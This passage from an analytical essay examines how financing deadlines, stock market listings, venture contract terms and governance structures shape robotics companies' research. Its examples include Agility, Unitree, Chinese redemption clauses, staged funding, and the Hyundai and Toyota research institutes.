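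The company would then test all three at sites that had supplied no data. People would score the attempts without knowing which version was running. Some sites would have a familiar job, such as folding laundry in a different laundromat. Others would have a job the robots had not done for any customer, and a few would use a different robot. Nobody should step in during the attempts, because a customer cares whether the robot finishes the job.

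To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 60% to 70%, the company would need about 350 attempts with each version. At ten minutes each, that is about 58 hours of robot time per version for each kind of site. The training would cost far more, but these companies already run studies of this size. Physical Intelligence trained eight versions of π0.7 from scratch to find out whether lower-quality recordings of T-shirt folding were worth keeping.

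If the customers' data helped only with familiar jobs, selling robots would be a good way to build a laundry or packing business, but research on general skills would still need separate money. If the data also helped with new jobs, the company would have to compare it with data it could have recorded itself. At Skild's ratio of checking to collection, an hour of data from a customer's site costs three quarters as much as an hour from hired operators, so it would have to be more than three quarters as useful to be the better buy. This comparison leaves out the engineers' time at the site and any profit or loss on the robots.

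Skild and Physical Intelligence probably both have enough data to run a small version of this test now, but each has a reason not to publish the results. A finding of no gain on new jobs would weaken Skild's claim that deployment brings a lead in data. Physical Intelligence has raised its money on the promise of a general model, so a large gain from customers' data would lead investors to ask why it waited so long to find customers.

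## How deadlines for selling shares shape a company's plans

It could take years to find out whether customers' data makes robots more capable in general, and many investors will have to sell their shares before then. Investors seldom need to order the company to plan around their deadline. If managers know that shareholders want to sell by 2028, they will favour work that looks finished by then, perhaps before anyone on the board mentions the date. A merger agreement, a planned stock market listing or a clause in an investment contract can set such a date.

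### Agility and the shell company

Agility Robotics, which makes the humanoid robot Digit, went public in November 2026 by merging with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a shell with no business of its own. A SPAC's organisers sell shares to the public, usually at $10 each, put the money in a trust and look for a private company to take over the shell's listing. They typically get about a fifth of the shell's shares for almost nothing, but those shares become worthless if the organisers don't complete a merger by a fixed date, often two years away. They therefore negotiate with companies under a deadline of their own.

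The shell's ordinary shareholders are in a safer position, because each can take their money out of the trust, with interest, when the organisers propose a merger. So when Agility signed its deal in June with Churchill Capital Corp XI, a shell run by the financier Michael Klein, it couldn't know how much cash it would receive. The deal valued Agility at $2.5 billion before the new money, according to The Next Web's *Agility Robotics is reportedly going public via a $2.5B SPAC deal* (2026). Either side could walk away if the deal hadn't closed by 31 December, as humanoid.guide's *Agility Robotics SPAC deal would take Digit to Nasdaq* reports.

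Turoczy (2026), in *Agility SPAC merger approved, with Nasdaq trading expected November 5, 2026*, gives the final sums.

| Source of money | Expected in June | Raised by November |
|---|---|---|
| Churchill's trust | About $420M | $164M |
| Share sale led by Foxconn | $200M | $201M |
| Later funding round | None planned | $100M |
| Total before expenses | Over $620M | $465M |

The owners of 61.5% of the shell's publicly held class of shares withdrew their money, about $262 million at $10.29 a share, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026). More than 84% of the votes cast had approved the merger, but shareholders can vote for a merger and still withdraw. Many also own warrants, which they keep after withdrawing and which have value only if the merger goes ahead.

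The shell's shares closed at $12.77 on the day of the announcement. Shareholders would not hand back a share for $10.29 if they could sell it for $12.77, so the price had presumably dropped close to the trust's value by the time they had to decide. Some shareholders may have had no interest in robots, since funds often buy shell shares as a safe place to keep cash.

A company in this position has to describe its future to persuade investors to stay. Crowe notes that a SPAC merger lets a company list largely on expectations. Agility's filing projected about 800 of the new Digits at work in 2027, 7,000 by 2030 and up to 25,000 by 2035. Renting out all 25,000 would bring in about $2.55 billion a year, more than 1,400 times Agility's 2025 sales. Agility cautions that the figures rest on many assumptions.

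The forecasts now serve as Agility's timetable. At the present cost of roughly $165,000 to build and install a Digit, 800 robots would cost $132 million and 7,000 would cost nearly $1.2 billion, more than twice what the listing raised. Agility will need a cheaper robot, lenders, or customers who buy instead of renting. All of these depend on making the promised version of Digit reliable and building it in volume. Teaching Digit a new kind of work in 2027 will compete for engineers' time with meeting a delivery forecast that any shareholder can look up.

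The merger closed on 4 November, and Agility's shares opened at $11.26 the next day (Rojas, 2026, *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*). By 24 November they had fallen sharply (finanzen.net, 2026), although the bank TD Cowen saw room for them to rise by about 160%. Customers are due to get the new Digit in 2027, so for now investors are judging the company mainly on promises. Agility keeps the $465 million even if its share price is low, but it would have to sell more shares to raise the same amount next time.

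### Unitree's listing in Shanghai

Unitree, a Hangzhou company that makes four-legged and humanoid robots, went public in August 2026 in the ordinary way, by publishing its accounts and selling new shares. Its revenue rose from 159 million yuan in 2023 to 393 million in 2024 and 1.70 billion in 2025, according to China Daily's *Unitree IPO draws spotlight to China's fast-growing humanoid robot sector* (2026). Its 2025 profit was 278 million yuan, or 591 million excluding one-off items. Humanoids grew from 1.9% of revenue in 2023 to 51.5% by late 2025, according to Caixin Global (2026).

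Many of these robots went to customers who wanted them for research and teaching, as Willow Garage's PR2 did, but they are also used for inspection and security patrols. Unitree shipped more than 5,500 humanoids in 2025, about a third of the world total, according to Xinhua's *Chinese robot maker Unitree soars on Shanghai market debut* (2026). The company thus built a profitable hardware business first and then asked public investors to pay for the harder research. In *Unitree targets IPO after revenue quadruples on robotics demand*, Lin reports that about half of the money was to go to research on robots and the AI that controls them, and the rest to new products and factories.

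A planned listing gives a company a reason to keep its costs down while buyers are studying its accounts, and to spend more afterwards. Unitree's research spending roughly fits this pattern. The table uses the totals and growth rates in Qianlong's *宇树上市后首份财报！净利润增长271%* (2026).

| Period | Revenue (yuan) | Research and development (yuan) | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September 2025 | 1,167M | 90M | 8% |
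| January to June 2026 | 1,152M | 136M | 12% |
| July to September 2026, including the listing | 665M | 127M | 19% |

But the timing of the increase suggests that Unitree wasn't postponing its spending. Research spending in the first half of 2026 was already two and a half times its level a year earlier, before any of the new money arrived. Profit also fell by 47.7% in the first quarter, according to Caixin Global, while the exchange was still reviewing the application. Research's low share of revenue in 2025 was probably because revenue more than quadrupled that year, and a company can't hire good researchers that quickly.

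Unitree's shares were down 4.3% by midday on 29 October, after its first earnings report since listing showed that third-quarter profit had fallen by about 17%, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Drops as Profit Shrinks 17%, R&D Expenses Surge 250%* (2026). If research had stayed at 9% of revenue, as it was a year earlier, costs would have been about 65 million yuan lower and profit would have risen. Profit for the first nine months rose 270%, but one-off items had depressed the 2025 figure. Without them, profit fell 19%, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026).

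The shares still cost 666 yuan that day, more than four times the offer price of 150.8 yuan. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, held 68.8% of the votes before the listing, so other shareholders can't make him cut research. They influence the company through the share price, and that influence may grow. Chinese law bars people who owned shares before a listing from selling them for at least a year, so Unitree's early investors must wait until at least August 2027. Anyone who bought at the June 2025 valuation of 12.7 billion yuan had made about 19 times their money on paper by late October. These investors would least want a year of heavy research spending and falling profits just before they can sell.

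### Redemption clauses in China

Unitree got through the exchange's review in a record 73 days, but most Chinese startups never list. Their investors commonly protect themselves with a redemption clause, which requires the company or its founder to buy back their shares at an agreed return if the company misses a target, usually a listing date. Chambers' *Venture Capital 2025 Comparisons* (2025), a guide written by lawyers, reports such clauses in more than 90% of Chinese venture and private equity deals. About two thirds of the clauses make the founder personally liable, partly because a Chinese company generally has to reduce its capital formally before it can buy back its own shares, which is slow if it has little cash and many creditors.

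Suppose an investor puts 100 million yuan into a robot maker, and the founder promises to buy the shares back for the original price plus 8% annual compound interest if the company hasn't listed in five years. If the company misses that deadline, the founder would owe about 147 million yuan. Suppose also, for simplicity, that his own shares would then be worth nothing. He can develop either a simple robot or a general-purpose one.

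| | Simple robot | General-purpose robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of listing in time | 80% | 40% |
| Value of the founder's shares if it lists | 300M | 700M |
| Founder's average gain without the clause | 240M | 280M |
| Founder's average gain with the clause | 211M | 192M |

The clause makes the simple robot the better choice for the founder, although the investor has said nothing about robots. Even if the founder only had to return the original 100 million yuan without interest, he would be indifferent between the two choices.

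The example assumes that he can pay. If he has only 20 million yuan to lose, the general-purpose robot is still better for him by a wide margin. People in his position usually cannot pay in full. Caixin Global (2024) cites the Shanghai law firm Lifeng Partners, which found that courts side with investors in over 82% of buyback disputes but that investors recover everything in only 4.62% of them. ECGI, a corporate governance research network, likewise says that investors have these rights on paper but that enforcement often stalls.

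Founders can still face personal consequences. Slashdot's *Chinese Venture Capitalists Force Failed Founders On To Debtor Blacklist* excerpts a newspaper report on investors who pursued founders' personal assets and had those who couldn't pay added to a national list of defaulters. People on the list face travel restrictions and will struggle to start another company. One founder recalled investors promising verbally that they would never enforce the clause that put founders' assets at risk.

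Lawsuits have become common because listings have become scarce. Caixin Global reported in August 2024 that Lifeng Partners estimated funds would have trouble selling about 130,000 investments in some 14,000 companies. Shenzhen Capital Group, a leading state-backed venture investor, sought lawyers for 35 buyback cases between the start of 2023 and September 2024, most of them over missed listing dates, according to Caixin Global.

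The courts have tried to limit how long founders can face these claims. Chen and Gao (2025), in *Venture Capital 2025*, explain that if a contract sets no period for using the right, the investor has six months after the missed target and then loses it. The rule spares founders a debt they could otherwise face for decades. It may also hurt some of them, because an investor who would have been willing to wait another two years now has to demand the money or give up the right. In February 2026, Caixin Global reported calls for investors to use the clauses in a "reasonable" way and described the clauses as far less reliable than many investors had assumed.

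Founders can refuse to sign a redemption clause. But in the Reuters report *Chinese startups suffer as IPO freeze prompts investors to exercise redemption rights*, Andrew Qian, who runs a Shanghai advisory firm, said that those who refuse will probably struggle to find investors. The clause also has some value to founders, because an investor with less to lose may accept a smaller stake or back a company that would otherwise get no funding.

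Robotics companies are hard to find among the published disputes. The Reuters report, for instance, describes a nanomaterials maker whose founder could no longer be reached after the company missed its deadline. But redemption clauses are so common that most Chinese robot makers have probably signed one. Those that raised money in 2021 and promised to list within five years are reaching their deadlines now, and the much larger sums invested in 2026 will come due around 2031. The best-documented case in robotics involves SoftBank's put option on its Boston Dynamics shares, which is similar to a redemption clause, but the party that had to pay was a carmaker with plenty of money.

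### What happens to research after a listing

Several of these dates push a company towards a stock market listing, so the effect of listing on research matters. Comparing listed companies with private ones doesn't isolate this effect, because companies often list just after a breakthrough and would probably have had fewer new ideas in the following years anyway.

Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared American companies that applied to list and did so with companies that applied and then withdrew. A company may withdraw because its research is going badly, so Bernstein used the movement of the Nasdaq index in the two months after each application. If two similar companies apply in the same year and the market drops just after one of them does, that company is more likely to withdraw, for a reason unrelated to its research. To check that these market movements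 didn't affect research in some other way, Bernstein also looked at two-month movements outside the application period and found that they had no effect on later patents.

The data covered nearly 2,000 companies that applied between 1985 and 2003, according to Andrews (2013), who described the study for Stanford's business school. Over the following five years, listing reduced the quality of a company's patents, measured by how often later patents cited them, by about 40%. The number of patents didn't change. Bernstein concludes that listed companies moved their research towards more conventional projects. (A 2011 draft of the study had put the fall at 50%.)

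Part of the decline came from inventors leaving, which they were about 18% more likely to do if their company had listed. The patents of those who stayed got 48% worse by the same measure. Listed companies also hired new inventors and bought other companies for their technology. Within five years, almost a third of their patents were bought, and these were better on average than the ones they produced themselves.

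One explanation is that inventors become rich when a company lists and own a smaller share of whatever they invent next. Another is that managers start choosing projects they can easily explain to the market. Bernstein found some support for the second, since patent quality fell less where the chief executive also chaired the board and so had less to fear from impatient shareholders. If this carries over to robotics, a founder like Wang, who holds a majority of the votes, should be better able to protect research than a manager who doesn't.

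The design also cannot show how companies change while preparing to list, the period that matters most for deadlines, because every company in the study had already prepared, including those that withdrew. If preparation had made them all drop risky work two years earlier, the comparison would not detect it. Both groups' patents were cited much more than those of companies that never tried to list, which suggests that preparation hadn't ruined their research, though it may only mean that inventive companies are the ones that apply. The result also applies best to companies that a bad month on the Nasdaq could deter from listing. A company that urgently needed cash, or one in high demand among investors, would have listed regardless.

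Unitree has also started looking outside the company for new ideas. On the day of its first results as a listed company, it announced a programme with Sequoia China to invest in young companies working on robots and related technology, according to Qianlong. Unitree will supply engineering help and Sequoia China the investing experience. This could be the beginning of what Bernstein describes, but Unitree is also spending far more on its own research, and it will take years to judge the quality of that research.

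### Money that nobody can ask for back

Bernstein doesn't conclude that listings are bad for innovation. In *IPOs and Innovation* (2012) he points out that the prospect of a listing may encourage people to found companies, that inventors who leave often start new ones, and that a company with access to the stock market can afford to buy technology it couldn't develop. A marketing study, *Going Public* (2015), predicted that companies would innovate more after listing but take fewer risks. Robotics may need more innovation of this safer kind as much as it needs risky projects. For example, making a hand that survives a million grasps is conventional work by the standards of patent citations, but no factory will buy a robot without one.

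A listing also removes the deadline that comes with venture money, since a listed company never has to pay its shareholders back. Unitree had 7.35 billion yuan at the end of September, enough to fund research at the third-quarter rate for more than 14 years with no further income, which is longer than any venture fund could promise. Only a tenth of the company's shares were new, so Wang got this money without giving up much control.

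A listed company is also harder for one backer to shut down. Argo AI closed when two carmakers stopped funding it, and Boston Dynamics will depend on Hyundai for as long as its own listing is postponed. If Foxconn lost interest in Agility and sold its shares, the price would fall, but Agility could still seek money from thousands of other investors. Having no carmaker in control also helps a company that wants to sell robots to competing carmakers.

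However, the benefit lasts only as long as the cash. Embark, a driverless-trucking company that listed in 2021, soon sold itself for a small fraction of its listing value, while another that listed the same year was still worth billions at the end of 2025 because investors kept believing in it. At its 2025 rate of spending, Agility's $465 million would last less than five years, and building the robots in its forecast would use up the money considerably sooner. Unless its income from renting and selling robots grows very quickly, Agility will have to raise more money from investors before 2030, so its managers already have reason to plan for the share price at that time.

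## Ownership and contract terms for pursuing both aims

Contracts and ownership rules can determine matters such as who may replace the chief executive and what the company must achieve to get its next payment, but they cannot remove the need for a company like Agility to raise more money. A founder who wants to do long-term research and still satisfy investors can choose from several such arrangements. All of them have drawbacks, and most have failed in at least one case.

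### What venture contracts divide

Kaplan and Stromberg (2003) obtained the contracts for 213 investments that 14 American venture firms made in 119 companies, mostly between 1996 and early 1999. The contracts divide ownership of the company's value, votes and board seats separately, so an investor can own less than half of a company and still have most of the votes. Many of the shares also depend on later events. For example, founders may earn some of theirs by staying for several years or meeting targets.

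| Average share held by | Investors | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the company, if the founders stay and meet every target | 46.7% | 31.1% |
| Value of the company, if they don't | 55.5% | 24.3% |
| Votes, if things go well | 53.6% | 33.7% |
| Votes, if things go badly | 62.3% | 24.5% |
| Board seats, when the deal closes | 41.4% | 35.4% |
| Board seats, if things go badly | 46.0% | 32.9% |

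Investors had a majority of the votes in about half of the financing rounds, but a majority of the board in only a quarter. In 61% of rounds, neither founders nor investors controlled the board, and directors whom both had approved held the deciding votes. An investor who wanted to end a research project therefore usually had to persuade one of these outside directors, so founders who care about research have reason to choose them carefully.

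Investors give up most of their special rights if the company does very well. In 95% of the rounds, their shares converted automatically to ordinary shares when the company listed, typically only if the offer price was at least three times what they had paid. Tripling their money in four years means a return of about 31% a year. A founder who dislikes his investors' vetoes therefore has his own reason to hurry towards a listing at a high price.

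The contracts are nearly thirty years old, and more than half came from software and telecoms companies. Still, 38.5% of the rounds went to companies with no revenue, and most robotics startups also begin without revenue.

### Why control should move when things go badly

Aghion and Bolton (1992), in *An Incomplete Contracts Approach to Financial Contracting*, gave the standard explanation for this shifting control. They consider a founder with no money and a wealthy investor. The investor cares only about money, while the founder also values other rewards, such as the satisfaction of seeing a robot walk. The two can't write a contract that covers every future decision, so they have to agree on who will decide.

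*Financial Contracting* (Hart, 2001) illustrates the problem with an example that adapts easily to robotics. Suppose a founder owns 10% of a company and its investor owns 90%. Continuing a humanoid project loses money but is worth $10 million to the founder in satisfaction and reputation.

| | Project going badly | Project going better |
|---|---|---|
| Money lost by continuing | $20M | $8M |
| Founder's gain from continuing | +$8M | +$9.2M |
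| Investor's gain from continuing | −$18M | −$7.2M |
| Both together | −$10M | +$2M |

The founder always wants to continue and the investor always wants to stop. Stopping is better for the two of them combined when the project goes badly (left column), and continuing is better otherwise (right column). A contract that gives the investor control when the project goes badly, and leaves it with the founder otherwise, leads to the better decision in both cases.

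Bargaining could sometimes fix a bad allocation of control. If the founder controlled the failing project, the investor could pay him between $8 million and $18 million to stop. But Goldstein explains in *Financial Contracting*, lecture notes from the Wharton School, that the investor then gets less money back and may refuse to fund the company in the first place. If the investor controlled the better project, the founder would need at least $7.2 million to buy permission to continue, and he has no money. Yerramilli, a finance professor at the University of Houston, adds that an investor who can always stop a project may threaten to close even a healthy one to get a larger share of it.

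The model gives control to whichever side's wishes come closest to the best joint decision, as long as the investor can recover the money, so it doesn't strictly imply that investors should take over only in bad outcomes. Hart points out that a very successful startup may need a professional manager in place of its inventor, in which case investors should gain control when things go well. He suggests that contracts seldom work this way because a founder won't work hard for success if it means losing his job. *An incomplete contracts approach to financial contracting*, a comment with nearly the same title as Aghion and Bolton's paper, shows that their main result needs an additional condition.

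An earlier version of the theory may suit robotics better, because disputes over general-purpose robots are usually about the odds of success. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, recalls that he and Aghion first assumed that founders and investors disagree about the odds, with the founder more optimistic. Their colleagues almost unanimously told them to change this assumption, so they used private satisfaction instead. In the earlier version, the founder keeps control where the two disagree most, which tends to be when the company's prospects are improving, and gives it up when prospects are poor.

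In practice, it is hard to define "badly". Kaplan and Stromberg found contracts that gave investors voting control if operating profit fell below a set level, three more board seats if the company's net worth fell too low, or a board majority if the company failed to recruit a chief executive within nine months. A profit trigger makes little sense for a company like Physical Intelligence, which loses money by design. A founder planning years of research would do better to agree on a technical result by a certain date, or a minimum amount of cash.

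### Paying in stages

In staged financing, investors pay in parts, and each payment depends on what the company has achieved. A milestone is the agreed test the company must pass to receive the next payment. Successive funding rounds are a loose form of staging. In about 15% of the rounds that Kaplan and Stromberg studied, investors also held back part of the money within a single contract, and in two rounds they paid only 5% at the start.

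The milestones were seldom about sales. The release of money depended on actions, such as hiring an executive or finishing a business plan, in 8.9% of all rounds, on financial targets in 4.2%, and on other results, such as completed clinical tests or an approved patent, in 3.3%.

The choice of test can determine which robot a company builds. The same invented company can spend $60 million on one of two projects. Project A is a single-purpose machine that returns $200 million in year 4. Project B is a general-purpose robot with a 30% chance of returning $1.5 billion in year 10. At a discount rate of 15%, an investor who pays everything at once nets $54.4 million in present value from A and $51.2 million from B.

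Now suppose the investor pays $20 million immediately and $40 million in year 3. For B, the second payment depends on a technical test. Half of such projects pass, and 60% of those succeed. The projects that fail the test would never have worked, so the overall chance of success is still 30%.

Net value of A = −20 − 40/1.15³ + 200/1.15⁴ ≈ $68 million

Net value of B = −20 − 0.5 × 40/1.15³ + 0.3 × 1,500/1.15¹⁰ ≈ $78 million

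| Terms | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| $60M at once | $54.4M | $51.2M |
| $40M of it delayed to year 3, no test | $68.0M | $64.9M |
| $40M delayed, with a technical test for B | $68.0M | $78.1M |
| $40M delayed, with a revenue test | $68.0M | −$20.0M |

The delay alone adds $13.7 million to either project. The technical test adds another $13.2 million to B because half the time the investor doesn't pay the $40 million, which makes B the better choice. The last row assumes A has enough orders by year 3 to pass a revenue test. B has nothing to sell by then, so it fails and the investor loses the first $20 million. A founder who reads the revenue clause before signing will build A, or start on B and turn it into something saleable during the second year.

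B's advantage depends on an accurate test. If the test wrongly stopped just 9% of the robots that would have succeeded, while the overall pass rate stayed the same, B would be worth no more than A. A test that every robot can pass wouldn't help either, because B would again be worth $64.9 million.

Measuring a robot's success rate accurately takes many attempts. Suppose a contract requires 90% success, and the test has to distinguish a robot that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time. With 20 attempts, the better robot fails the test about 8% of the time and the worse one passes about 40% of the time. With 100 attempts, these errors fall to about 1% and 10%. The parties also have to settle where the test takes place and whether anyone may help the robot. Otherwise, the founder could spend the third year getting the robot to work well in only one room.

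Kaplan and Stromberg found that contracts in volatile, research-heavy industries relied less on explicit targets and more on shares that founders earn by staying. This is probably because any single measure is a poor guide to how such companies are doing. The board then judges the founder's overall performance, which avoids a misleading test but makes the founder more dependent on the directors' patience.

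SoftBank made its second payment to Cruise conditional on a commercial milestone, the best-known one in robotics. SoftBank sold its stake before making the payment, and General Motors supplied the money instead. An independent company that had hired engineers because it expected the money would have been in serious trouble.

### Founder shares with extra votes

Some founders keep control by holding shares that carry more votes than everyone else's. If a founder's shares have ten votes each and all others have one, he keeps a majority of the votes as long as he owns more than about 9.1% of the shares. He can sell a lot of stock to pay for research and still choose the directors.

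Google's founders kept shares with extra votes when they listed the company in 2004. In robotics, Wang Xingxing has majority control of Unitree through such shares, and the founders of Aurora, a driverless-truck company, have shares with ten votes each. Bernstein's study of stock market listings offers indirect evidence that protecting managers from shareholder pressure helps research.

Extra votes protect the founder's decisions, so nobody can make him continue research he has tired of or stop developing a hopeless robot. The structure therefore gives up the useful part of Aghion and Bolton's arrangement, the transfer of control in bad outcomes. Some companies reduce this problem by making the extra votes lapse after a number of years or when the founder leaves. Outside investors may pay less for shares with little voting power.

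Voting control doesn't help founders much when the company needs money from the investors they have outvoted. Travis Kalanick held a large block of votes at Uber, but resigned as chief executive in 2017 after several major investors demanded it. In 2020, Uber sold Aurora the driverless-car unit that he had championed.

### Public benefit corporations

A public benefit corporation is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns. In Delaware, where most venture-backed American companies register, directors must also consider the people their company affects and report to shareholders on that purpose at least every two years.

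Public benefit corporation status would help a robotics company most when someone offers to buy it. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company who have decided to sell control generally have to seek the best price. Directors of a public benefit corporation may turn down a higher bid because it would defeat the company's purpose. If Kiva had been a public benefit corporation whose charter committed it to supplying warehouses in general, its directors would have had a legal reason to refuse Amazon. They could still have chosen to sell, and Amazon's price of $775 million was a good reason to do so.

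Public benefit corporation status puts little burden on a company, which also makes it weak. Only shareholders, who normally need about 2% of the shares, can sue over the company's stated purpose, even when it mentions customers or patients. A simple majority of shareholders can vote to drop the status. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, registered as a public benefit corporation in Nevada in 2023 and gave up the status the next year, though few people noticed until 2025.

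A purpose such as "safe robots for elderly people at home" also leaves the research plan largely open. A company could pursue it through twenty years of laboratory work or by selling a simple walking aid next spring.

### A trust or foundation with power over the board

A founder who wants a firmer commitment can give board seats to an organization that does not want to sell its shares. No leading robot maker appears to have done this or registered as a public benefit corporation, though some small companies may have adopted such a charter unnoticed. The nearest examples are the AI developers Anthropic and OpenAI.

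Anthropic is a public benefit corporation whose Long-Term Benefit Trust owns a special class of shares. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, but their shares let them elect a number of directors that rises in stages to a majority. They can therefore choose directors who would accept lower profits for the sake of safety.

The trust's critics doubt that it could withstand a serious conflict. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety commitments, argued in 2024 that it might be powerless, because a large enough majority of shareholders can change its powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had disclosed the rule but not the size of the majority. The company defends the rule as a way to correct mistakes in the design of a new kind of institution. Both points are reasonable, but investors need to know the size of the majority to judge how much control they are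 giving up, and researchers need it to judge how well the trust protects them.

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit laboratory and in 2019 added a for-profit arm that capped investors' returns. The non-profit's board had full legal control, and in November 2023 it used that control to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

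In October 2025, OpenAI turned the for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation and removed the limit on returns. The OpenAI Foundation, as the non-profit is now called, received about 26% of the shares and kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Critics such as the consumer group Public Citizen expected the company to dominate the foundation in practice. One reason for concern was that nearly the same people sat on both boards, so the directors would mostly be supervising themselves.

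The 2023 episode showed that a board's legal power is limited by what the company's staff and funders will accept. Trustees could tell a robot company to keep its research team, but they wouldn't have the cash to pay it. They would be more useful for blocking a specific event, such as a sale to a buyer who plans to keep all the robots. Anthropic and OpenAI have both raised very large sums, so investors will accept such terms from a company they badly want to own. A startup that needs $10 million for a fruit-picking arm would probably find them harder to convince.

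Willow Garage helped set up a non-profit, now called the Open Source Robotics Foundation, to protect its software, the Robot Operating System (ROS). Most of the foundation's engineers worked for a commercial subsidiary, which the foundation sold to Intrinsic, an Alphabet company, in December 2022. The foundation kept responsibility for ROS, and everyone could still use the software, but Alphabet now employed many of the people who knew it best.

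### Several small strategic investors

A company can also avoid depending on one industrial backer by taking smaller sums from several. Skild AI's investors include Samsung, LG, Schneider Electric and a hospital operator. None of them alone could shut Skild down the way Ford and Volkswagen together shut down Argo AI.

Suppose each strategic investor has a 20% chance of withdrawing in a given year. A company with one backer has a 20% chance of losing all its industrial money that year. With three unconnected backers, that chance falls to 0.8%, but the chance that at least one withdraws rises to 49%. The founder will spend more time replacing investors but much less time facing closure.

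The calculation fails if the same troubles affect all the backers, as happened with Argo's two carmakers. A hospital group and an electronics maker are less likely than two carmakers to cut their budgets in the same month. Strategic investors from different industries are also less likely to compete with each other, and a company would hesitate to show the startup its factories if a rival had a seat on the board.

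Small investors have less reason to help, however. In the earlier example, a corporation with a 20% stake gained $6 million by lending the startup engineers at a cost of $5 million. With a 5% stake, it would gain only $1.5 million, so it would send the engineers only if its own business gained at least another $3.5 million from the robots. A founder who wants a factory to test in may have to accept one large backer and protect the company through the contract instead.

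### Limits on exclusivity and data rights

Strategic investors often ask for exclusivity, which bars the startup from selling to their competitors. A founder can try to limit this to one industry or a few years, or make it depend on the investor buying a minimum number of robots. These limits let the startup sell to the rest of its market while the investor keeps its head start.

The length of an exclusivity term can determine whether a startup should accept it. Suppose a carmaker offers $20 million today for five years of exclusivity in car plants. The startup expects that without exclusivity it would earn $12 million in profit from other carmakers in each of years 3, 4 and 5, once its robot is reliable. At a 15% discount rate, those profits are worth $20.7 million today, slightly more than the offer. Two years of exclusivity would cost the startup nothing, because it has no robot to sell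 to other carmakers before year 3, so it should accept even a small payment for that shorter term.

Founders should be equally careful with a right of first refusal, which lets an investor match any offer for the company. The founder still gets the full price if the investor matches an offer, but other buyers may not bother to bid if they expect the investor to match every good one. That could leave the founder with a single bidder.

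The contract should also settle data rights, since a factory may refuse to let its recordings train a robot that a rival will rent. One compromise lets the startup train on the robot's movements and failures if it deletes product designs and anything that identifies the site. Another gives the customer a lower price in exchange for broader data rights. A startup that signs away these rights to win its first large order may have plenty of revenue three years later but no data it can use to train its robots.

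These limits depend on the company staying independent, as Kiva's customers found after Amazon bought it. Customers can ask for a promise of spare parts and support that binds any buyer of the company, though such a promise lowers what a buyer will pay.

### Two research institutes

A corporation can also separate the two aims by putting long-term research in a dedicated institute and leaving products to another company. Hyundai and Toyota have both tried this, with institutes led by well-known roboticists.

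Hyundai Motor Group announced the Boston Dynamics AI Institute in August 2022. Hyundai and Boston Dynamics, which it controls, promised more than $400 million in initial funding. Marc Raibert, Boston Dynamics' founder, became the institute's executive director. Kim (2022), in *Hyundai to set up Robot AI research institute in US*, calls it a "research-first organization" that would work on the hardest problems in advanced robots. Its research areas were robots' reasoning, physical skill and body design. In New Atlas' *Hyundai launches $400-million Boston Dynamics AI institute*, Raibert said "sustained funding" was part of what made its structure unique. The institute later became the Robotics and AI Institute (RAI).

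Toyota set up the Toyota Research Institute in January 2016 with $1 billion for five years. Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota will establish new artificial intelligence research and development company* lists the institute's business as advanced research and product planning. In Claims Journal's *Toyota’s US Robotics Boss Promises AI Technology Within 5 Years* (2016), the institute's head, Gill Pratt, who had previously run DARPA's contest for disaster robots, describes a looser role. He said "our job is to explore what is possible," and that staff would move back and forth between the institute and Toyota's other divisions, including robotics, but that company strategy was not part of his work.

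| | RAI Institute | Toyota Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Starting budget | Over $400M | $1B over five years |
| Average spending | About $100M a year, if the money lasted four years | $200M a year, as planned |
| Mandate | Basic problems of movement, handling, perception and intelligence | AI and robotics research, plus product planning |
| Main route to products | Joint work with Boston Dynamics | Staff exchanges, a Toyota programme for robots at work, partners |
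| Owner in late 2026 | SoftBank | Toyota |

RAI's results reached a product through a joint project with its sister company, Boston Dynamics, to train Atlas by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error. Boston Dynamics wanted Atlas to learn to coordinate its arms and legs during complicated contact with objects, without engineers dictating each movement. Robert Playter, then its chief executive, said the collaboration would speed up development of the abilities that make robots like Atlas useful. Boston Dynamics could choose the parts of the research it needed, and the institute didn't have to ship a product.

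Toyota's institute has had more routes for bringing its research into the parent company. Its main robotics work is on what it calls large behavior models, which learn tasks from demonstrations, much like the robot foundation models of Physical Intelligence and Skild. Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers* describes Toyota's Global AI Accelerator programme, through which the company is developing robots that use these models. Pratt is also Toyota's chief scientist, so he can speak for the research within the parent company.

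The institute also funds outside work. Automotive Fleet reports that Toyota pledged $50 million for university research centres, on top of another investment meant partly to improve production efficiency. Toyota Research Institute's *Advancing collaborative research* describes a later university programme in which Stanford professors are developing wearable systems that record people's movements and sense of touch to train the behavior models.

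According to its list of announcements, Toyota Research Institute formed a partnership with Boston Dynamics in October 2024. Toyota's research thus went into Atlas, a robot owned by a competing carmaker. The researchers get an excellent humanoid to work with, but Toyota's shareholders may wonder what they get. An institute that doesn't have to support a product can apply its ideas wherever they work best, but another company may then get the benefit.

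Toyota kept funding its institute beyond the original five years. Hyundai's first $400 million for its institute has run out, according to Le Fil Robotique's *SoftBank rachète le Robotics and AI Institute de Marc Raibert* (2026), which summarises reports by The Robot Report. SoftBank completed its purchase of the Hyundai-funded institute in November 2026 for an undisclosed price, after a US government committee reviewed the deal for national security risks. It is not publicly known whether the institute will keep its independence or its research priorities. It was still hiring for 24 positions. SoftBank also owns part of Skild, which could use the institute's work on learning in simulation, but SoftBank has announced no joint projects.

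Hyundai may have sold the institute because it lost patience with research. The sale came as Hyundai was reorganising its robotics business around commercial machines, which fits that explanation, but neither side has given a reason. The sale ended the institute's "sustained funding" from Hyundai after about four years. It also shows the weakness of this arrangement, which kept the institute separate from Boston Dynamics' products but left it subject to Hyundai's decisions.

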